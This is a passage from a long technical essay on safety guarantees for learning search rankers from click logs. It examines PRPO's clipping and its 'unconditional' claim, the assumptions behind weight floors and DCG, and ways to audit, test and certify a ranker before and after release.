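At a million searches, PRPO allows weights up to 10,000 times the old weight. It is then nearly the same as the plain doubly robust estimator, so it reaches the same final score.

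### Simulations with inverted clicks

To test safety without a correct click model, Gupta and colleagues reversed the users' behaviour. The probability of a click became

P(click on d at position k) = 1 − (aₖ · R(d) + bₖ)

The estimator still assumed the ordinary trust-bias model. A fully relevant item that is always ranked first now never gets a click, so its estimated relevance settles at −1.86. A completely irrelevant item ranked second gets clicks in 74% of searches, so its estimated relevance is 0.91.

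The safe doubly robust method did worse as the log grew, whatever its δ. Even at δ = 0.01, the strictest setting, its penalty for the logging policy falls from about 3.9 at 400 searches to 0.08 at a million. The plain doubly robust estimator did so badly that most of its results lie outside the published graphs.

For PRPO, this test used fixed ranges, with c set to 1, 0.65, 0.5 or 0.25. With c = 1, nothing should change in theory, but PRPO did fall below the logging policy before about 400 searches, probably because the learner had to estimate the old weights from a short log. After that, it never did. The wider ranges led to losses that eventually stopped growing. The largest were about 12% on Yahoo, 10% on MSLR and 20% on Istella. In the short version of the work, Gupta and colleagues add that the losses appeared stable beyond a million searches.

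This is the best evidence for PRPO. The clicks it was trained on were thoroughly misleading, yet a billion searches did no more harm than a million, while the method built on a click model kept getting worse. But the evidence covers only one kind of misleading user on three datasets. Gupta and colleagues call these users "maximally adversarial", but inverting every click may not be the pattern that harms PRPO most. A worst case would combine misleading clicks with pages on which only the top result is relevant, and average scores over test queries would hide a large loss on a few such pages.

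The measured losses also can't be treated as limits set by the range. With c = 0.5, the range is 0.5 to 2, but the weight of an item that was always on the page can change only by a factor between 0.6 and 1.67, so the item can move anywhere on the page without leaving the range. The range mainly affects items that enter the page, leave it or appeared on it only some of the time. The rest of the protection must come from something else, such as how similar in relevance the results on a page were.

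### Why one setting can't do both jobs

The two experiments used different versions of PRPO. The version with the best final score used a range that widened as the log grew, while the version that withstood inverted clicks used a fixed range. Gupta and colleagues didn't report results for the widening range, set by 100/N, with inverted clicks. At a million searches, that range would have been 0.0001 to 10,000, so PRPO should have done about as badly as the plain doubly robust estimator. They also didn't report how much improvement the fixed ranges gave up when clicks were reliable, except for c = 1, which gives up nearly all of it.

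No choice of range would combine the two results. Suppose two populations of users leave identical logs, in which B gets more clicks than A after correction for position. In the first population, people click what they want. In the second, most of the clicks come from a seller promoting B, and the real users want A. A method that uses only the log must return the same policy for both. If it eventually puts B first in every search, the first population gets its best ranking, but the second can lose 37% of its utility. If it must never reduce any population's utility by more than 5%, the weight floor from the previous section lets it put B first in at most 13.5% of searches, even after a billion searches.

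More data reduce random error, which is the argument for widening the range as the log grows, but they don't reduce the error from a wrong click model. Adaptive clipping therefore protects a company from errors in its click model while the log is short, but the company gradually comes to depend on that model. With 1/log N this happens slowly, since the ceiling is still only about 21 at a billion searches. Lasting protection requires a fixed range, which means the ranker will never reach the optimum implied by the clicks.

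### The case for using it

Gupta and colleagues argue that PRPO gives practitioners direct control over how far a new ranker can depart from the old one. Engineers can set the range without first deciding whether a click model fits their users, and they can keep their existing estimator and training method. The thesis adds that user preferences differ between markets and shift quickly in areas such as news, where relying on a single model of behaviour could do harm. This is a sound reason to prefer PRPO to training on clicks without any restraint. But the control is less direct than it sounds, because the same range of 1/1.15 to 1.15 can mean a loss of 9%, 29% or 53% for one item, depending on the page.

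The first of two limits Gupta states is that the method assumes a stochastic policy, one that varies its rankings at random, which some companies can't or don't want to deploy. In the two-item calculations, at e+ = 1.30, a stochastic ranker puts B first in 51% of searches and A loses 19% of its weight. But if the company trains this ranker and then always serves its most likely order, B comes first every time and A loses 37%. Gupta suggests developing a safety method for rankers with a fixed order.

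The second limit is that all the evidence comes from simulated clicks on datasets with expert labels. Gupta and colleagues haven't tested PRPO on real users' clicks or in an A/B test, which would compare the old and new rankers on randomly chosen groups of visitors. The thesis lists both as future work.

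## Which assumptions remain in a guarantee called unconditional?

Suppose a company sets PRPO aside and simply enforces the weight floor, so that every item keeps at least 90% of its old metric weight on every query. The guarantee is then

U(π) ≥ 0.9 · U(π₀), where U(π) = Σ_d w(d) · R(d)

A guarantee called unconditional holds for any pattern of clicks, but users can still end up with much worse results. The formula relies on the assumptions that the old policy deserves protection, that the weights match what people look at, that a page's value is the sum of its items' values, and that relevance stays the same when the ranking changes.

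### A baseline that nobody tested

Gupta and colleagues assume their ranker is safe because it serves live traffic, but that only means nobody has switched it off. Suppose a scam site ranks first for "renew passport". Under the floor, the new policy must give the site at least 90% of its old weight, so the company can't remove it without breaking the guarantee.

The formula also assigns the harmful scam a value of zero, and the proof of the floor doesn't cover items with negative value. If the scam ranks fifth and the four results above it each lose 10% of their DCG weight, its weight can rise by two-thirds, from 0.39 to 0.64, without violating the guarantee. Preventing this would require a ceiling on weights, like the one quantilizers put on probabilities.

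Medicine has the same problem with non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is at most a set margin worse than an existing one. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* points out that such a trial presupposes a standard treatment supported by good evidence, and that comparing two unproven therapies is usually uninformative. *A victim of its own progress* (Lev, Borovoi and colleagues, 2026) discusses a worse case, in which the existing drug does not work in a particular trial and even an inert pill can pass. Similarly, if the old ranker in a search system finds nothing relevant for a query, U(π₀) is zero and every possible page meets the guarantee.

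### When each release becomes the next baseline

If the floor is 90% of the baseline and each release becomes the next baseline, an item can fall to 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of its original weight after ten releases. A user who wanted only that item would then have lost 65% of their utility.

Drug B passes a comparison with drug A, drug C passes a comparison with drug B, and small losses add up unnoticed. Medical researchers call this bio-creep. Lev and colleagues recommend basing the margin, at least in part, on the original trials of the reference drug against placebo.

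Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, simulated trials with the margins and sample sizes of 174 real ones to estimate how many inferior treatments pass. Assuming that half of the proposed treatments were worse than the existing one, 36% of those that passed were worse. Assuming that 69% were worse, the figure was 52%. In both cases, the test removed only some of the worse treatments.

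The weight floor alone does not rule out losses, because it accepts any ranking within the limits, even a worse one. These losses may not cancel out over time, because if a seller keeps buying clicks for one product, every release may shift weight in the same direction.

Losses stop compounding if the company keeps the original ranker as the baseline or divides one total allowed loss among the releases. To keep 90% of the original's performance after ten releases, each release may lose only about 1%. Under either option, the ranker can never move far from the original unless someone decides, on other evidence, that a later version is as trustworthy. The company also has to keep a working copy of the original, because a stored list of old rankings doesn't include newer documents.

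### Attention built into the measure

Gupta and colleagues write that the effect of PRPO's clipping "only depends on the metric and the logging policy". In their experiments, however, the training weights come from the trust-bias model, while the reported scores use DCG weights. The table shows how much weight an item loses when it moves down the ranking, under these two sets of weights and under the examination rates that Gupta and colleagues used in 2023 to simulate users.

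| Move | Trust-bias weights | DCG weights | Examination rate of 1/k² |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to second | 21% | 37% | 75% |
| Third to fourth | 7% | 14% | 44% |
| First to fifth | 40% | 61% | 96% |

A limit that looks strict in the first column may be very loose for people who read only the top of the page. For instance, a 90% floor on DCG weights allows the company to swap the third and fourth results in 72% of searches, because this lowers the third result's average weight by only 10%. If three results fit on a phone screen and users don't scroll, someone who wants the result originally ranked third will see it in only 28% of searches.

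Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2023), in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*, worked out when DCG equals the reward that a recommender would earn from live users. Their derivation needs five assumptions:

- What happens in one session doesn't affect another.
- Whether a user views an item depends only on its rank.
- The reward from an item doesn't depend on the other items.
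- Reward equals the item's quality times the chance that the user views it.
- The logging policy gave some exposure to every item that the new policy would show.

Four of these assumptions concern users, and together they amount to the position-based model. The usual form of DCG also assumes that a user views an item with probability 1/log₂(rank + 1), which Jeunen and colleagues consider unlikely in real applications.

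They also compared DCG with a week of results from a live experiment on a short-video platform with over 40 million users. On the main feed, DCG with the usual discount correlated closely with the daily number of explicit signals, such as likes (0.97 for the old ranker and 0.86 for the new one). For implicit signals, such as watching a video to the end, the correlations were only 0.57 and 0.05. They suspect this is because tapping on a video takes users out of the main feed, so whether they finish it depends heavily on what else is there. Replacing the usual discount with estimated viewing rates and correcting the signals for position raised the new ranker's correlations to 0.91 for explicit signals and 0.17 for implicit ones. These figures are imprecise because each rests on only a few daily totals.

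In a second feed, DCG increased for all 20 changes that the live experiment had established as improvements. This is good evidence that DCG can be used to identify a better ranker. But the test included no harmful changes, so it can't show how often DCG would also increase for one of those.

Likes and completed views are not the same as satisfaction either. *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013) describes an earlier study that compared four ranking measures with three ratings of user satisfaction. Only two of the twelve correlations were significant, and neither involved DCG.

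### Pages that are worth more or less than their items

The utility formula adds up the values of the items as if each item's value did not depend on the items around it. *RewardRank* (Bhatt, Thekumparampil and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a search for "laptop bag". Sorting by relevance alone can fill the top of the page with bags of the same colour and style, which may attract fewer buyers than a varied page. The paper also mentions the decoy effect, in which a less attractive product makes people more likely to choose a similar, better one.

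Even a floor of 100% can't protect against this. Suppose a shop sells two black bags and two red ones, and a page has room for two bags. Half of the shoppers want black and half want red. The table shows an old and a new policy, each of which chooses between two pages by coin toss.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Shoppers who see their colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Black 1, red 1 | Red 2, black 2 | 100% |
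| New | Black 1, black 2 | Red 2, red 1 | 50% |

Each bag appears equally often in each position under both policies, so no weight has changed and the formula gives the same utility. But half of the shoppers now see nothing in the colour they want. The floor allows this because it limits how much weight each item loses, not which items appear together.

Bhatt and colleagues tested how much such effects matter by instructing a language model to play the shopper and take brand, colour, position and irrelevant products into account. They trained rankers on the model's purchases and compared NDCG, computed from purchases in the original data, with the share of pages that led to a purchase.

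| Ranker | Share of pages with a purchase | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.497 | 0.496 |
| LambdaRank | 0.523 | 0.406 |
| PiRank | 0.528 | 0.408 |
| RewardRank | 0.561 | 0.401 |

Of these four orders, the one with the highest NDCG led to the fewest purchases. RewardRank, which learns to predict the value of a whole page, led to the most purchases with the lowest NDCG. The two measures can therefore disagree, but this result doesn't establish how often they do for real shoppers, because the simulated shoppers were told to care about colour and brand.

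Their other simulation used a position-based click model fitted to Baidu's logs. RewardRank again did best, with at least one click on 53.6% of pages, against 52.5% for the next best method. But in that model, sorting by relevance is the best order, so the result provides no evidence about how items affect each other.

Mixing the old and new policies does cover such effects. If the old ranker handles a random 90% of searches, users keep at least 90% of whatever value they got from whole pages, provided this value is never negative and searches don't affect each other. This is safer than a floor on items, but it leaves much less room for improvement.

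### When relevance responds to the ranking

The proof of the floor multiplies an item's old and new weights by the same R(d). If the release changes relevance from R₀ to R₁, the floor gives only

Σ_d w(d) · R₁(d) ≥ 0.9 · Σ_d w₀(d) · R₁(d)

The guarantee compares the new ranking with how the old one would perform under the conditions the release has created, whereas users would compare the new ranking with what they had before the release.

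Suppose a policy ranks two video makers, A and B, with relevances of 0.8 and 0.4, and puts A first. With DCG weights of 1 and 0.63, its utility is 1.05. A new policy moves a tenth of A's weight to B. A can't live on 90% of the previous income and starts making cheaper videos, so A's relevance falls to 0.4. The new utility is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.73 × 0.4 = 0.65, which is a loss of 38%, although the guarantee allowed at most 10%. A new policy can also change users' tastes, for example if people who see fewer documentaries lose interest in them.

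A company can repair the formula by assuming that every item keeps at least a share g of its relevance. Under that assumption, users keep at least 0.9 · g of their utility, which is 72% when g = 0.8. But g depends on how people will react, so the company needs evidence for the value it chooses.

Kiyohara, Yao and Dean (2025), in *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics*, modelled such reactions. In their model, exposure attracts content providers, more providers make better content possible, and better content attracts viewers. A group of providers with size λ and exposure e changes according to

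new λ = (1 − η) · λ + η · λ̄(e)

where λ̄(e) is the size that this exposure can sustain and η is how fast the group reacts. In one simulation, a policy that always recommended the best immediate match concentrated exposure on a few groups. The others shrank, and in the long run viewers were worse off than with random recommendations. With linear reactions, the team proved that this greedy policy is best if growth in the number of providers improves content equally in every group.

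A weight floor would slow this concentration but might not prevent the decline, because when viewers leave, providers lose views even if they keep their full share of every page.

Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change what they predict. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) give the example of a navigation app that predicts a traffic jam, which never forms because drivers avoid the road. They ask what a company can learn from a sample of users when both the sample and the wider population react to its predictions. In the worst case, the sample's reaction confirms the predictions while everyone else's contradicts them. They prove limits on the error, provided that reactions change continuously with the prediction and the data. In their analysis of German employment records, the limit grew as predictions sent more job seekers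 to training, so a model could reliably learn less about the population as it changed it more.

Search companies face a similar problem with pilots. A new ranking that serves 1% of searches barely affects sellers' incomes, so the company can't learn from the pilot how sellers will respond when the ranking serves every search.

Changes that the ranking doesn't cause are much less of a problem for the floor. If an election changes what people want, it does so under either policy, and the floor holds for any relevances, including next month's. This is an advantage over methods that have to forecast. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, observe that if the environment can change arbitrarily, past data give no information about any policy's future performance, so they assume that performance follows a smooth trend. Their method forecasts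 the performance of both policies and releases the new one only if its lower confidence bound is above the old one's upper bound.

The remaining assumptions exclude sudden jumps in the environment and changes caused by the system's own past actions. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) addresses the second case, but it needs a structural assumption about how the environment changes.

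### A different mix of queries

A guarantee about average utility also depends on what people search for. Suppose a new ranker gains 0.02 points on shopping queries, which make up 95% of searches, and loses 0.30 on health queries, which make up the other 5%. The average rises by 0.004, so the ranker passes even with a margin of zero. If an epidemic raises health queries to 20% of searches, the same ranker lowers the average by 0.044. People with health questions were worse off from the start, but there were too few of them to make the average fall.

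Jeunen and colleagues give a starker example, though to make a different point. One recommender earns 1 point in each of two situations, and another earns 0 in the first and 2.5 in the second. Replacing the first recommender with the second raises the average from 1 to 1.25, but users in the first situation go from 1 point to 0. NDCG, which normalises each score before averaging, gives the first recommender the higher score. A limit on the average loss in DCG therefore doesn't limit the average loss in NDCG.

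*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) estimates future performance when both the mix of users and their preferences change. On a music service, for example, people want different songs at weekends. To predict performance next Saturday, the method gives weight to records from earlier Saturdays and uses a separate model for whatever the day of the week doesn't explain. The log must contain periods that resemble the future one, so the method is of little help in an epidemic if the log doesn't cover an earlier one.

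A floor that the company enforces on every query holds for any mix of queries. PRPO doesn't enforce one. Its objective includes clipping terms only for queries in the log, but the trained network also ranks results for new queries. PRPO's theorem doesn't cover those new queries, so more searches fall outside the theorem as the mix changes.

Even when a floor is properly enforced, one group can bear the whole loss. Suppose 2% of a site's users want results in Welsh, and a new policy takes 10% of the weight from every Welsh result and gives it to English ones. The average across all users may well rise, and nobody loses more than the permitted 10%, but the users who want Welsh results lose the full 10% on every search.

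### Is "unconditional" a fair name?

There is a good case for calling the guarantee unconditional, because Gupta and colleagues define the word as safety "without assumptions about user behavior". They point out that users differ so much that a company may not be able to tell whether a click-model guarantee applies to it. By contrast, a company chooses its own baseline and measure, and can examine both before release. Click-model guarantees also take the baseline, the measure and stable relevance for granted, so removing the click model is a gain with no loss. Gupta and colleagues also disclose the remaining assumptions by stating both the utility formula and what they assume about the production ranker.

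Several of the remaining assumptions are themselves about user behaviour: how far down people read, whether one result spoils or improves another, and how audiences and sellers react to a release. A guarantee can hold for every pattern of clicks and still depend on these assumptions. The paper's abstract also goes further than the definition, stating that PRPO "always maintains safety" and that this carries over to real-world applications. A manager who has to approve a release could easily read this as a promise about what will happen to users.

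Researchers differ on which methods they consider free of assumptions. Bhatt and colleagues cite the PRPO work among methods that often focus narrowly on position bias or "make strong assumptions", and present RewardRank as free of explicit modelling assumptions. But RewardRank depends on a learned model of a page's value, and they added a correction to its training because that model can be wrong.

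"Unconditional" is accurate if it refers to clicks, and for the weight floor it is also accurate for any fixed set of relevances. But it is misleading as a description of what users will experience. A company that enforces the floor could instead write: "Whatever users click, each query keeps at least 90% of the DCG it had under the March ranker, provided relevance doesn't change in response to the new ranking." Readers could then ask whether the March ranker was good and whether DCG measures what they care about.

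## How can a guarantee be checked before and after release?

A company that promises that each query will keep at least 90% of its old DCG can check before release that ranking changes stay within the limit, because this only requires comparing metric weights under the two rankers. Checking that users are no worse off is harder, because tests on old logs assume that future users will resemble past ones, and live tests expose people to the new ranking.

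### Auditing the weights

A weight audit runs the old and new rankers on the same sample of queries and computes every item's metric weight under each. By the weight-floor theorem, the smallest ratio of new to old weight determines the largest share of utility that a query could lose. The sum of the weight reductions gives the largest loss in points.

Suppose the old ranker always shows A, B and C in that order. The new one keeps this order in 80% of searches and shows C, A, B in the other 20%.

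| Item | Old weight | New weight | Ratio | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0 |

The query keeps at least 93% of its old DCG and loses at most 0.10 points, whichever items are relevant, so it meets a 90% floor.

When a ranker randomises over many orders, calculating the weights exactly is often too slow, so the auditor has to estimate them by drawing rankings. The estimate of A's new weight has a typical error of 0.015 after 100 draws and 0.005 after 1,000. The true weight is only 0.026 above the floor, so 100 draws are too few to be confident that A passes.

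The audit needs no clicks, but it covers only the sampled queries. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen searches fails, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all searches would fail. On a site with 10 million searches a day, that still allows nearly 10,000 failures a day. These failures could matter a great deal to the people who enter those queries, but they would lower the average DCG by at most about 0.003, which is 0.1% of the 2.95 points that a five-result page can lose.

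The company can close this gap by computing the ratios for every search and serving the old ranking whenever a ratio falls below the floor. This requires running both rankers on every search.

### Testing a new policy on held-out logs

An audit limits the possible loss but cannot show that a policy is an improvement, because that requires data on outcomes. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the log to find one candidate policy and the rest to compute a lower confidence bound on its performance. If the bound is below the required level, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays in place.

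The search uses the training data to predict what each policy's lower bound would be on a log the size of the test set. Among the policies predicted to pass the test, it chooses the one with the best estimated performance. When data are scarce, it is limited to mixtures of the old policy and a new one, which makes it less likely to pick a policy that looks good by luck.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill. With a bound that adds no false assumptions, the algorithm never changed the policy when given 50 recorded attempts, but it found improvements with 900, or with 400 if it searched only mixtures. A version that ran the algorithm repeatedly with an approximate bound found improvements with as few as 50. In the repeated experiments, the algorithm approved a bad policy less than 0.6% of the time, below the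 5% that δ allowed.

Once a test has influenced which policy the company releases, its data also affect later candidates, so testing those candidates on the same data is no longer fair. Thomas and colleagues still recommend keeping old test data, because the larger test set matters more in practice. Chandak and colleagues also reuse test data, and in their experiments the resulting error could be negligible compared with the error from wrongly assuming that the environment never changes.

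Splitting the log does not reveal a wrong click model, because the same error affects the estimates from both parts. Weighting whole rankings avoids this problem but leaves very few matching records.

The test also covers only the users in the log, not the ones who will see the new policy. Jagerman (2020), in *Efficient, Safe and Adaptive Learning from User Interactions*, found that estimates from logs can be biased when preferences change over time. In *InvEvolve*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write rules for ordering stock, and approve a rule only if it does well when replayed on past demand. Their guarantee explicitly requires "replay transfer", meaning that an advantage on past demand carries over to the future. They can replay any rule on the recorded demand, whereas a search log doesn't record what users would have clicked on a different page.

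### A safe choice or a safe objective

A company can make training cautious, as the click-model method and PRPO do, or train without restraint and be cautious about what it releases. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, take the second approach. Their Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA) trains a new policy with ordinary IPS while the old one serves users. It switches only when

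lower bound for the new policy ≥ upper bound for the deployed policy

The new policy then collects data of its own, including data on rankings that the old one never displayed.

With δ = 5% for each bound, the theorem gives a 90% probability that SEA does not switch to a worse policy at a single comparison. But SEA repeats the comparison after every interaction, and the theorem does not cover the whole sequence. SEA also trains and tests on the same log, whereas the bounds are for policies chosen independently of the test data. Jagerman and colleagues saw no bad release in their simulations, and a version that compared the two estimates without confidence bounds was also safe.

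How much improvement SEA missed by being cautious depended on how users clicked. When clicks were almost random, SEA never replaced the old ranker on two of three search datasets, although a method that experimented on users from the start was able to improve. On the third dataset, that method performed worse than the old ranker, which SEA kept in place.

A release test accepts or rejects the whole policy, so uncertain changes on a few queries can block good changes on the rest. A cautious objective can accept some changes and reject others, but it doesn't check the finished policy, so it works well alongside a release test.

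*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines abstention with a held-out test for decisions with two options, such as whether to treat a patient. The method finds several policies that perform almost equally well on the training data. Where these policies disagree, the new policy can abstain and leave the decision to the baseline. The method then tests the combined policy on held-out data by computing a lower bound on its improvement over the baseline.

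Abstaining makes the test easier to pass because cases in which the two policies agree cancel out of the comparison. Suppose the logged decisions were made by tossing a coin between two options, and half of the outcomes were successes. A new policy reverses every baseline decision, which raises the success rate by 30 points for a fifth of people and has no effect on the rest. The average gain is 6 points, but with 1,000 test records the lower bound on this gain is typically about −1.4 points, so the policy fails. If it reverses decisions only for that fifth and abstains for everyone else, the average gain is still 6 points but the lower bound is about +2.7, so it passes.

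Sawarni and colleagues try several levels of abstention and divide δ among the tests. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, the rate of wrong approvals was at or below the permitted 5%. A policy that never abstained did better with 500 records or fewer, but abstention produced the most frequent and largest improvements with 1,000 or more. The method assumes that nothing unrecorded influenced both the decision and the outcome, and that both options had at least a minimum probability of being chosen in every situation. The test relies on a normal approximation, so its guarantee is not exact for small samples.

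### Certifying a policy as the log grows

These tests work best with a fixed amount of data, but a company would rather look at the results as they arrive and stop when the evidence is strong enough. Wang (2026), in *The Certification Exponent*, presents a test that allows this. It works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the new policy is better. After each log entry, the gambler's money changes by a factor of

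1 + λ · (W − 1) · r

where r is the reward, W is the probability of the logged action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and λ is the size of the bet. For a sequence of actions, W is the product of these ratios.

If the new policy is no better than the old one, the bet doesn't make money on average. The probability that the money ever reaches 1/δ times the starting amount is then at most δ, however often the company checks. With δ = 5%, the company can approve the new policy as soon as the money reaches 20 times that amount.

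Suppose a website chooses between two banners by coin toss, and visitors click the first banner 20% of the time and the second 40%. The new policy would always show the second. With λ = 1/3, each click on the second banner raises the gambler's money by a third, and each click on the first lowers it by a third. Reaching 20 units takes roughly 180 visitors on average. The gambler can do better by also placing fair bets on which banner comes next, which gain nothing on average but offset some of the losses from the main bet.

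Wang derives the smallest average number of records that any such test needs if it limits false approvals to δ in every possible environment. For the two banners, the minimum is 124. In simulations, Wang's best method typically used 1.13 to 1.64 times the minimum. In one example with a minimum of 2,349, it used about 3,650 records, while a bound like that of Thomas and colleagues, recomputed each time the log doubled, used about 65,500.

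The minimum also determines how much a better estimator could help with whole rankings. Suppose an engine chooses uniformly among 30,240 rankings and gets a click on 50% of pages, while the new policy always shows one ranking per query and would get a click on 60%. By Wang's formula, any test that is valid for all users needs at least about 500,000 searches on average, whichever estimator it uses, because the log contains so few of the new policy's rankings.

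Gaps in the log can make it impossible to approve a new policy. Wang generated 40 random problems in which the old policy never took some of the new policy's actions. No valid test could approve the new policy in 26 of them, including 18 where it was better than the old one.

Users can behave in any way during a recorded session, and their behaviour can depend on everything earlier in that session. But sessions must be independent and come from an environment that doesn't change. The logging probabilities must also be known, and the company must choose the new policy without looking at the test data.

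### What can simulated users show?

A company can test a method thousands of times in simulation without risk to anyone, which can reveal programming errors and show how much data the method needs. But if the clicks come from a click model, the simulation cannot show whether real users follow that model. In their ranking experiments, Jagerman and colleagues used the same formula to generate position bias and to correct for it, so SEA's success there shows that the method works when the correction is right.

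An adversarial simulation deliberately violates the assumption about user behaviour. A single failure disproves a claim that a method is safe for every user, but a success, such as PRPO's results with inverted clicks, is evidence of safety only for the behaviour the researchers tested.

For a finished ranking, the weight audit gives the worst possible relevances directly, so the company doesn't have to search for the worst users. Adversarial simulation is more useful for finding click patterns that lead the learning method to a bad ranking. A realistic test might include a seller who repeatedly clicks on one product, or people who leave after one good result.

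In some problems, researchers can calculate the worst case instead of guessing it. For each of 21 simulated problems, Wang computed which environment is hardest to tell apart from the true one, among those where the new policy is no better than the old. At δ = 5%, Wang's method wrongly approved the new policy in 2.5% of runs in these environments, and in 4% on the worst problem. This supports the proof and also checks the code, which a proof cannot do.

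The same approach can measure how much harm a false assumption can do. In one of Wang's tasks, the new policy has to remember a signal while the old policy takes some random actions. Assuming that those actions don't affect what happens later reduces the number of records needed for approval by a factor of about 2.4 with one random action and about 13 with three. In the worst-case environment, which violates the assumption, the test that relied on it approved a useless change in every run. Wang also proves that, with three random actions, any test that needs so few records must make the same mistake at least 47% of the time. A click model also gives an answer from far fewer records, but it can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

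### Releasing to a small share of users

A live A/B test of the old and new rankers measures what people do, so it needs no click model. It also needs much less data than a log of random rankings, because every search in the test group shows the new policy's ranking. In the example where 50% of the old ranker's pages and 60% of the new ranker's get a click, about 150 searches with the new ranker give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% level, if the old ranker handles far more searches. If the new ranker's rate is also 50%, it takes about 2,500 searches to show that the rate has not fallen by more than 2.5 points.

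In a live test, people see the new ranking before anyone knows whether it is good. Jagerman identifies this as a risk of learning through live changes. As with other mixtures of old and new policies, a test on 1% of searches can normally reduce total utility by at most 1%. But people in the test group may lose a much larger share of their own utility, so an audit should come before the test.

Checking the results repeatedly can make an ordinary test misleading. If the two rankers are equally good and the company runs a two-sided 5% test after each of ten equal batches of data, it will find a "significant" difference at least once about 19% of the time. To limit the total chance of a false positive to 5%, the company can decide on ten looks in advance and use a 0.5% level at each. It can also use a test that stays valid under continuous monitoring, such as the betting test.

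The company should write down its stopping rules before the test starts. The rule for harm can be more sensitive than the rule for success, because stopping a good ranker by mistake only delays an improvement, whereas releasing a bad one affects everybody. For example, the company might stop for harm at a 20% error level but approve a release only at 5% or less.

A live test still measures only what the company records, such as clicks, which can rise while satisfaction falls. It may also include too few people with rare queries to detect harm to them. And a small test can't reveal how a whole market will react, as the example of sellers' incomes showed.

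After release, the company can keep a small random group of users on the old ranker and continue to compare their results with those of users on the new one. This detects when changes in what people want make the new ranker worse than the old one. It can miss harm that affects both groups, such as sellers lowering their quality after the release, so the company should also compare current results with those from before the release.

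### Certificates for training data

Some guarantees cover only the data used to train a policy, though they look like guarantees about the policy itself. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) studies simulated robots that learn by imitating recorded runs, some of which broke a safety limit. A model learns from comparisons of short clips to score how safe each run looks. The method keeps the runs that score above a cutoff and uses 200 labelled runs to check them. It tests the strictest cutoff first, then loosens it until a test fails. If the strictest cutoff fails, the method issues no certificate.

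In the main experiments, a certificate means that at most 25% of the selected runs are unsafe, with an error probability of 10%. It requires correct labels and a random sample of runs, but no assumption about how accurate the scores are. Haroon and Fleming certify the training set and only report the policy's behaviour. On 15 tasks, 12 of the trained policies stayed within the safety limit on average, but the method issued only four certificates, so most of the safe policies had none.

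Safe data don't guarantee a safe policy either. For comparison, Haroon and Fleming trained policies only on runs labelled as within the limit. The resulting policies still exceeded it on three of the 15 tasks, and on one of those the average cost was 33 against a limit of 25. A policy that imitates safe runs imperfectly can get into situations that those runs never contained. Similarly, a search company that removes suspicious clicks from its log may have good reason to trust the remaining clicks, but it still has to test the ranker trained on them.

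Haroon and Fleming also call their guarantee unconditional, meaning that δ limits the probability that the method issues a certificate *and* the certificate is wrong. This sense of the word is unrelated to users, and δ does not limit the share of issued certificates that are wrong. If δ is 10% and the method issues certificates in only 20% of runs, up to half of its certificates could be wrong. Release tests have the same property. If every policy that a team proposes is slightly worse than the old one, a 5% test will approve at most 5% of them, but every approved policy will be worse.

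| Check | What it can establish | Main assumptions | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight audit | Largest possible loss for each query | The metric reflects what users value; relevance stays the same | Queries outside the sample |
| Test on held-out logs | Improvement for past users | Known logging probabilities or a correct click model; stable users | Rankings missing from the log |
| Simulation with the same click model | Errors in code; data needed | Users follow the model | Whether the model is true |
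| Adversarial simulation | Whether chosen behaviour breaks the method | The simulated behaviour is relevant | Behaviour nobody tried |
| Live test | Effect on the people tested | Random assignment; valid stopping rules; no effects between groups | Rare queries; market-wide reactions |
| Training-data certificate | Share of bad examples in the data | Correct labels on a random sample | What the trained policy does |
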